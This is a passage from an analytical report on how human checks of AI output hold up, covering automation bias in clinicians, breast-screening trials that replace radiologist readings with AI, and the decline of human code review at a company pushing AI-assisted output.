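Written advice from a chatbot can also mislead trained people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which for one group contained planted errors in three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered the flawed recommendations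 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered only sound ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores on the three affected cases by about 28 points.

A checker can record the right answer and still be swayed by a wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee doctors wrong AI estimates of cancer risk in simulated breast cases. In 19.4% of the cases they placed in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate. An auditor who checked only the categories would have counted those cases as successes.

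People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. How hard the advice is to check seems to matter more than its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This may be why the pharmacists did comparatively well. They had a picture of the right pill on the screen and could settle a disagreement by reading the imprint, whereas a radiologist has no image of the same breast with the answer marked.

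### Rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are more inclined to answer that there is no target.

In the earlier example, a good AI tool left the human checker only 50 errors among 100,000 items, and the checker missed 10 of them. If the checker caught only 60% of errors instead of 80% because they were so rare, 20 would get through. This could happen even if the checker ignored the machine's advice entirely, so warning people about automation bias would not remove the effect.

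Experiments on automation bias mostly leave this effect out, because researchers fill their test sets with errors to get enough data. Two thirds of the mammograms in the study by Taib and colleagues showed cancer. In the Swedish screening programme that Sánchez describes, ordinary double reading finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. The catch rates in such experiments are therefore probably higher than in routine work, with or without AI.

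Sorting cases by risk deliberately changes how common problems are in each group. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI selects the cases for a reader, the higher share of cancers may unconsciously shift the reader's threshold for calling something abnormal. This could be a reason to limit human checks to high-risk work, where checkers would see errors often enough to expect them. Anyone spot-checking the low-risk work would see fewer errors and so be less likely to expect them.

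### Unaided performance after AI arrives

Deferring to a machine on one case does not necessarily make a person less able to judge the next. Most of the evidence that it might comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial of 685 patients in which such a tool raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

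Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four Polish centers introduced it with those done in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall has at least three possible explanations. The doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas. They may have kept the skill but looked less hard because they had grown used to working with the tool. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, one expert suggested that specialists may put less effort into their own decisions after AI arrives. A third possibility is that the patients differed. Detection figures would look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Doctors who have lost skill need retraining,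 reduced effort might recover as soon as doctors know they are working without the tool, and a change in patients needs no remedy.

HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that, in the adjusted analysis, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times higher odds of a detected adenoma than younger patients. Age alone could explain the fall only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 25 percentage points, which is unlikely, and the association with AI remained after adjustment for age and sex. But adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences between patients, and Sánchez adds that seasonal variation or existing trends could have affected a comparison of three-month periods. A group of centers that did not adopt AI would have helped to rule those out. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which covers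 effort as well as skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory result.

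| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. Detection fell for six of the 13 doctors, rose for five and barely changed for two.

The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after the tool was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients but not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once people stop using AI, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool, since it did not raise their detection rate.

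The trial is also too small to exclude a decline. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval is consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI may also help people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with it later performed better colonoscopies, although they studied only six doctors. The declining reserve of skill in Gan and Gan's model is therefore a plausible risk that has not been clearly demonstrated in medicine.

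### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. This makes the human check independent again, but it requires a full human reading of every item. Lester and colleagues describe a 2022 study of veterinary radiologists, who agreed less with the AI, trusted it less and found it less useful when its advice came after their own decision. Their agreement fell whether the AI was right or wrong. Answering first thus makes people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad, so its net benefit depends on how often the machine is right and how disagreements are handled. If another person settles them, as in arbitration, the organization can keep both answers.

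Lester and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina that compared three arrangements: a recommendation with an explanation before the person decided, a recommendation with an explanation afterwards, and an explanation with no recommendation. People decided more accurately under all three, but only those who received just the explanation, and so had to reach a conclusion themselves, also learned from the exercise. That arrangement looks promising for an organization worried about how well its staff can work without AI.

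Showing people an explanation alongside a machine's recommendation has had mixed results. Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* summarizes a simulation in which six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases designed to mislead them. When the tool highlighted the image regions behind its output, the rate fell to about 17%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a different experiment, in which clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that chance could explain. An explanation probably helps when it points to something the checker can quickly verify, and otherwise may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

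The Pakistani trial is weak evidence about training because every participant had taken the course. Planted errors still misled some physicians, but the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Changing the machine's settings is another option. Taib and colleagues argue for setting AI tools to miss fewer cancers, because the readers in their study could dismiss false alarms. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study could not, so this advice suits experienced staff better. It also slows reading. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks on the image to 34 seconds with four or more.

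### Pressures that a mock task leaves out

Pharmacists in the trial by Lester and colleagues each spent about an hour on the tasks and received $150 for finishing. No customers were waiting, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. In a real pharmacy, a missed error can injure a patient and make the pharmacist legally responsible, which should make people more careful than they were in the trial. But a backlog and a manager who counts prescriptions per hour would tend to make them less careful. The experiments included neither kind of pressure, so they cannot show which has the stronger effect.

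Participants also knew that researchers would score every answer. At work, a checker may never learn about a missed error, and nobody may be measuring the checks. Raising an alarm at work also carries a risk for the checker. A junior radiologist who wrongly overrules the software may have to explain the decision to a superior, while one who wrongly agrees with it can point out that the software made the same mistake.

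An hour of mock tasks is also too short to show what months of mostly correct advice do to attention, such as whether code reviewers begin to approve changes out of habit. Participants had to answer every item and could not skip a check, shorten the list or ask a manager whether the step was still necessary, all of which staff in a working pharmacy or clinic can do.

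## Trials that remove a human reader from breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence on dropped checks, where researchers have tested AI in working programmes and followed tens of thousands of women. They most often remove the second reading of a mammogram.

The second reading finds few extra cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer per 2,300 second readings. The UK also has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

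A screening programme knows within months how many cancers it found, but the ones it missed come to light later, often when a woman notices a lump. Those that appear before the next screening round are called interval cancers. They are a better test of removing a human reader than the number of cancers found, because the count does not come from the readers. Interval cancers are rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women in the largest trial, so a useful comparison takes about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up.

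### One radiologist and AI

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

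| First-stage readers | Images flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI caught 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. It also produced more false alarms, but most were dismissed in discussion. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions.

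AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and nearly halved the number of recalls. In this arrangement, people would still judge everything the AI flagged but would not look at the other 94% of images.

Both radiologists still read every image during the study, so nobody worked as the only human reader. A sole reader might take more care, or might rely on the AI as Sagan expected guards to rely on each other. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the panel was too ready to dismiss a flag that came only from the AI, knowing that two radiologists had seen nothing. With only one radiologist reading the images, the panel might recall more women and find more cancers.

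The study cannot compare interval cancers either, because every woman had all three readings. A cancer that appears later counts against every combination that missed it, and nobody can tell which combination would have prevented it in practice.

### Arbitration after an AI reading

Evaluations of Google's mammography system in the British National Health Service (NHS) show how much depends on the people who settle disagreements. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader.

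Those figures compare one AI reading with one human reading, before arbitration, and count any cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but it marked the exact site in only 58% of those. It would also have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

Warren and colleagues tested whether the gain would remain after arbitration. Using 45,602 mammograms from two London centers, they had 22 readers, working in pairs, review the cases that each arrangement would have sent to arbitration. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The final detection rates were 7.8 and 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that chance could explain.

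The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators could also consult earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyze, and a suspicious spot that has not changed in three years looks less worrying. They had good reason to be skeptical, because the AI also raised 3,124 false alarms, of which they overruled 2,307.

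None of these studies let AI do the arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI increased the number of cases sent to human arbitrators by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulations based on past readings may underestimate the extra arbitration.

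### Which of the two readers to replace

In a Danish simulation using 249,402 mammograms, Elhakim and colleagues (2024) replaced each reader in turn with AI. Replacing the second reader lowered sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, by about 1.6 percentage points, while replacing the first made no detectable difference.

The reader's position matters because a simulation deletes one recorded reading and keeps the other. If senior staff do a programme's second readings, replacing the second reader removes the stronger of the two. If second readers can see the first reader's verdict, their recorded answers already include some of the first reader's work, which stays in the data after the simulation deletes the first reading. Either practice could make the first reader look easier to replace. The second reader could see the first verdict in four of the five British services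 that Kelly and colleagues studied. Second readers there caught 46% of invasive cancers and first readers 43%.

A programme that relied on such a simulation and replaced its first reader might get worse results than the simulation predicted. The remaining radiologist would see the AI's assessment in place of a colleague's, a situation that produces automation bias. If the programme replaced the second reader instead, the remaining radiologist would form an opinion before seeing any other. The choice matters little in Stockholm, because neither reader sees the other's answer and each takes the next unread image.

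### A second reading for high-risk images only

The Swedish MASAI trial kept the second human reading but limited it to the images most likely to show cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. An AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of images at each score. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies, that top tenth had contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, so the second reader would still see most of the cancers that screening could find.

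The trial also changed the first reading. Radiologists knew the risk score of every image, and when the score was 8 or more, they looked at the image unmarked and then with suspicious areas marked. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of dropping second readings from that of giving the remaining reader AI support.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

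| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231). False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

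The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20% with AI, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. A difference of 12% could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), but the press coverage credits it to AI. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

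The higher share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). But this share rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer interval cancers appear later, so the increase doesn't show that interval cancers were prevented. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its share would still have been 78%.

In total, the AI group had 65 more diagnosed cancers than the other group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumors. Ordinary reading would probably have found some of the extra cancers in a later round, and finding them earlier is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may never have caused harm. Results from the next screening rounds should help to tell these apart.

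### Images that no radiologist reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by testing a procedure in which no person looks at low-risk images. Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two procedures to the same 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara labeled images it scored 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

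| Outcome | Ordinary double reading | AI procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Images with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI procedure cut readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers. It also led to about 220 more recalls, a relative rise of 14.8%, well above the 5% that the researchers had set as acceptable. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls met the target, which does not fit these numbers. Detection of carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so, rose by 35%, compared with 10% for invasive cancers.

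Double reading found 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed. In 11 of these cases, the AI had scored the image as low-risk, so no radiologist read it under the AI procedure. In the other 13, two radiologists with AI support missed the cancer. Nine of the 11 low-risk cases involved tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays at several angles, although fewer than half of the women had that examination.

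The gain in detection came from the AI-supported reading of the higher-risk images, not from leaving the low-risk images unread. A programme could use that support and still read every image. Reading the low-risk images as well might have raised the total detected from 228 to 239.

Researchers know about the 11 cancers in unread images only because ordinary double reading continued. In a programme without it, those cancers would have gone undetected until they caused symptoms or a later screening found them. Researchers also cannot count interval cancers separately for each procedure, because every woman had both.

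A milder form of this change keeps both readers but shortens their readings. In Germany, two radiologists still read each mammogram, but they spent 43% less time on images that AI had tagged as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. By the definitions used here, those readings were thinned. The study covered 463,094 women, and detection was higher with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without it, so the shorter readings did not come with an overall loss in detection. The overall rate does not show whether radiologists missed any cancers among the images tagged as normal because they spent less time on them.

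### Programmes that have changed routine practice

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. Nicholls explains in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital's radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. The remaining radiologist does not see the AI's output before reading, so the human check stays independent.

AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports early results from before and after the change. Reading time fell by 36%, and patients' wait fell from five or six weeks to nothing. The two readers flagged more images (8.7%, up from 7.4%), but the hospital recalled fewer women (2.5%, down from 2.8%).

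The effect on cancer detection is less clear. The reported rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women, a gain of about 15%. But the reported counts, 93 cancers among 16,217 women before and 154 among 26,629 after, give rates of 5.7 and 5.8. On those counts, detection stayed level while recalls fell, which would still be a good result for half the human readings.

The Danish capital region also uses AI routinely. Radiologists there found 70 cancers per 10,000 screenings before AI and 82 after, according to University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* adds that false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings and that the readers' workload fell by a third. The lower workload suggests that many images no longer receive two full human readings. Small tumors rose from 37%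 to 45% of the cancers found.

Neither programme had a comparison group, so new equipment or a different mix of women could also have changed detection from one period to the next, though the change would have to be large to produce the whole Danish increase.

Both programmes track how many women they recall, how many of those turn out to have cancer, and how much work the readers do. These figures are available quickly. The Stockholm team expected its first interval cancer results by June 2025, but the figures Dembrower presented that September, as Nicholls reports them, cover only recalls, false positives and detection.

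### The case for removing readings

The best argument for removing human readings is that radiologists can find far more cancers by spending the time elsewhere. In Córdoba, two radiologists made 39,834 readings of low-risk images and found 11 cancers that the AI procedure would have missed, or about one for every 3,600 readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites an average reading time of 59 seconds, which would mean about 59 hours of reading per cancer. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, so the true figure is probably higher.

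The same study, in Aberdeen, shows a better use for those hours. After two radiologists had read the mammograms as usual, AI flagged 1,345 of them for senior readers to check again. The senior readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers that double reading had missed. That is one cancer for every 122 extra checks, or about two hours of checking per cancer.

Requiring a second human reader also does harm when a programme cannot staff the role. A woman who waits six weeks for two people to read her mammogram gets her diagnosis later than she would if a radiologist and an AI system read it the same day. Fewer recalls would spare healthy women anxiety and biopsies. The MASAI trial, which made the most cautious of these changes, kept at least one radiologist for every image and did not raise interval cancers beyond the limit set in advance.

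How far this argument extends depends on which reading a programme removes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. In the Korean study, AI assisted a single reader and no reader was removed. MASAI offers the only randomized evidence on interval cancers, and it supports limiting the second reading but not leaving images unread by a radiologist. ecancer quotes Gommers as saying that the procedure still needs at least one radiologist.

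### Thresholds, time and skill

Each trial tested one AI system at one threshold, the score above which it flags an image. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that most studies also use one site and one manufacturer's machines. Software updates can change the results too. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara put 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in the top risk group, compared with 87.1% for an older version. That update would have helped a programme like MASAI's, but later updates might not improve the results.

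An AI's threshold can stop suiting a clinic, as Kelly and colleagues found. They set the threshold on mammograms from around 2016, then ran the AI at two London services in 2023 and 2024 without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines partly explained the AI's higher rate. The team noticed the problem within two weeks and raised the threshold.

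They noticed quickly because the AI was flagging too much. An AI that drifted towards flagging too few women would save more work and look like an improvement. The missed cancers would surface over the next two or three years, and in a programme that had stopped reading low-risk images, nobody would have had the chance to spot them earlier. Continuous monitoring, which Karolinska Institutet (2023) calls for after any introduction of AI, therefore needs people to read some of the images that the AI classifies as normal.

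The radiologists in these studies were also better prepared than future readers may be. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and those in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years. They had learned what a normal breast looks like by reading thousands of normal mammograms. Under the Córdoba procedure, radiologists would read about a third of the images and find cancer in 20 of every 1,000 they read, compared with about 6 in ordinary screening. The higher rate could help them stay alert, but trainees would see far fewer of the normal variations that are easy to mistake for disease.

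The MASAI radiologists also knew which group each image belonged to. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read an image may take more care during a trial than in the fifth year of routine work. No trial has run long enough to measure this or to show how well radiologists read alone after years with AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the MASAI team is now studying how AI changes the radiologists' own performance.

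Little of this evidence applies directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. AI can add a check there, for instance by flagging a mammogram that the radiologist has cleared and sending it to a second specialist. If an American clinic instead used AI to reduce human readings, no radiologist would read some women's mammograms. The closest evidence on this comes from the Córdoba trial, but radiologists in that trial still read every image.

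## Company records of code review under AI adoption

Software companies rarely remove a human check as deliberately as the screening trials removed a reading, but their systems log who reviewed each pull request, when, and whether it merged. The fullest record comes from the company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output. He and colleagues followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

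The company makes customer-support software for other businesses and puts no limit on its engineers' use of AI coding tools. Its output target had a twelve-month deadline and was measured only by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Output approached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work. A more cautious model by He and colleagues links AI use to a rise of about 1.5 times. They regard the company as close to a best case for AI tools.

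### More changes than reviewers could read

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, because each developer produced more and the number of active developers grew by about half. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Under this load, human review fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests, and AI review overtook it. Substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

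Because the total tripled, these percentages alone don't show how much work people were doing. The table converts them to counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but substantive reviews grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The company seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for written review, and most of the extra changes got either a silent approval or no human review.

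Two of the five losses appear in these records. AI replaced the human check on many changes. By April 2026, 84% of pull requests had an automated review, so at most 16% had no review. No human reviewed 32% of pull requests, so at least half of those had an AI reviewer.

The remaining human review also seems to have become less thorough. Human reviewers left written comments on 44% of the pull requests they reviewed before the change and 31% afterwards, even though the later pull requests were longer and gave them more to comment on. This evidence is less direct, because a programmer can read code closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting.

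### The queue as the cause

If reviewers skipped AI-written code because they trusted it or found it tedious to read, AI-written pull requests should have received human review less often than others. To test this, He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests were 0.2 percentage points less likely to get a human review, a difference that chance could easily explain.

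Reviewers even seem to have spent slightly more effort on the AI-written changes. These received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection, without going through more rounds of revision. The decline in review affected all code about equally, which suggests that the length of the queue caused it. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time for each one, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

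The waiting times fit this explanation. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through substantive review, not because people had caught up. Among pull requests that did get a substantive review, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

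Some of the loss of human review was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The earlier loss may have had causes besides the queue. Automated review overtook human review soon after the target was set, and reviewers who knew that an AI had already read a change may have felt less responsible for it, as Sagan's account of redundant guards would predict. The target also gave engineers a reason to write their own code before reading anyone else's, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The study cannot separate these influences, which is one reason to also look at open-source projects, where no manager sets such a target.

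The comparison between AI-written and other changes also has limits. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and some unlabeled changes may have involved AI, which would make the two groups look more alike. By the end, few unlabeled changes were left to compare. The result also covers only how reviewers chose which changes to review. AI probably still caused the overall decline by increasing the volume of changes.

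### Whether more errors got through

The company's own quality measures showed little sign of trouble. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of all pull requests. At April 2026 levels of AI use, their model estimates that reverts per developer were 1.4 times the earlier level and all pull requests were 1.8 times.

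He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes more often. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base within seven days of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, and the difference between the two increases was small enough to be chance. The increase in bug fixes may therefore only show that these authors were busier.

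This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a third of the changes had needed a human reader to be safe, reverts should have jumped. A smaller or slower loss would be hard to see in these numbers, for several reasons:

- The merge rate depends on the check itself. A more lenient reviewer approves more changes, good and bad.
- A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.
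- The measures leave out customer-facing incidents, security holes that nobody has found yet, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year.
- The follow-up test compares AI-written changes with others. It does not compare changes that a person reviewed with changes that nobody did, which would be the direct test of a dropped check.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. They made up about one in seven pull requests before the target, and at those growth rates they would make up about one in five. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell which. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles than people do, which makes fixes easier to count, but this did not explain the whole increase.

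### Figures from a larger sample

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports much worse outcomes. It uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged without any review, human or AI | +31.3% |
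| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Faros sells software that analyzes engineering data, and the report recommends the kind of monitoring and AI guidance such a company can provide. This commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing the numbers, but the method is weaker than the sample size suggests. AI adoption has risen nearly everywhere, so the high-adoption quarters are mostly the later ones. Anything else that changed over those two years, such as layoffs, a growing product or better logging of incidents, would look like an effect of AI. Faros also published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so the report would omit any that stayed stable.

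The two incident figures are also hard to reconcile. If incidents per month rose 57.9% while incidents per pull request rose 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose 16.2%. With a constant number of developers, that rise and the monthly figure would imply that incidents per pull request rose about 36%. The measures may come from different groups of companies, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have pulled up the average. An increase in incidents per change is more believable than the claim that they more than tripled.

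The figure for unreviewed merges is a relative change, so it could describe a rise from 10% to 13% of pull requests or from 1% to 1.3%. If it is a count of unreviewed merges rather than a share of all merges, about half of the increase would come from the rise in total merges.

Faros AI and He and colleagues agree that review slowed as AI use grew, but they disagree about the remedy. Faros AI argues that the problem is the code submitted for review, and that adding reviewers treats only a symptom. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes would have strained reviewers even if every change had been good. Faros AI still accepts that every change should pass some check before merging, with people covering the riskiest systems.

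### Amazon after its outages

Freudenburg's account of safety cuts suggests that a company that has scaled back a verification step too much might restore it after an accident. Amazon is the best-known possible example, but Amazon and the press disagree about what happened.

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour period when shoppers could not check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026, *Fortune*) cites a *Financial Times* report that a document prepared for an internal meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026, *Fortune*) describes a reported plan to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted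 changes.

Amazon rejects this account. According to its statement, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Business Insider, as summarized by NDTV, described internal documents that suggest a broader rule. For 90 days, engineers changing about 335 of the systems most important to shoppers had to document each change in an approval tool and get two people to review it. The senior vice president in charge called this "controlled friction." Amazon's denial and this report can both be true if the rule covered every change to those systems. In that case, Amazon temporarily added human review where failures would do the most damage and did not single out AI-assisted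 work.

None of this shows that AI had removed a sign-off in the first place. According to NDTV, the March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders and followed a change that someone had deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process, so the check still existed. It is unknown whether people skipped it more often after engineers began using AI. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, which could have weakened its checks regardless of AI.

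An earlier outage provides firmer evidence of an added check. In December 2025, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services failed in one region. GeekWire reports that the *Financial Times* blamed Amazon's AI coding tools for at least two such failures. Amazon replied that there had been only one, and that its cause was a misconfigured access setting that could have led to the same problem with any tool. But in the same statement, Amazon said it had added "mandatory peer review for production access," meaning access to the systems that customers use.

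By the autumn, Amazon's engineering leaders were also warning that counts of code changes and reviews could do harm as targets. Their memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls these counts "deeply flawed" but adds that they have so far tracked the results that matter fairly well. Amazon had used one of the counts as its target. The leaders recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

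### How many bugs AI reviewers find

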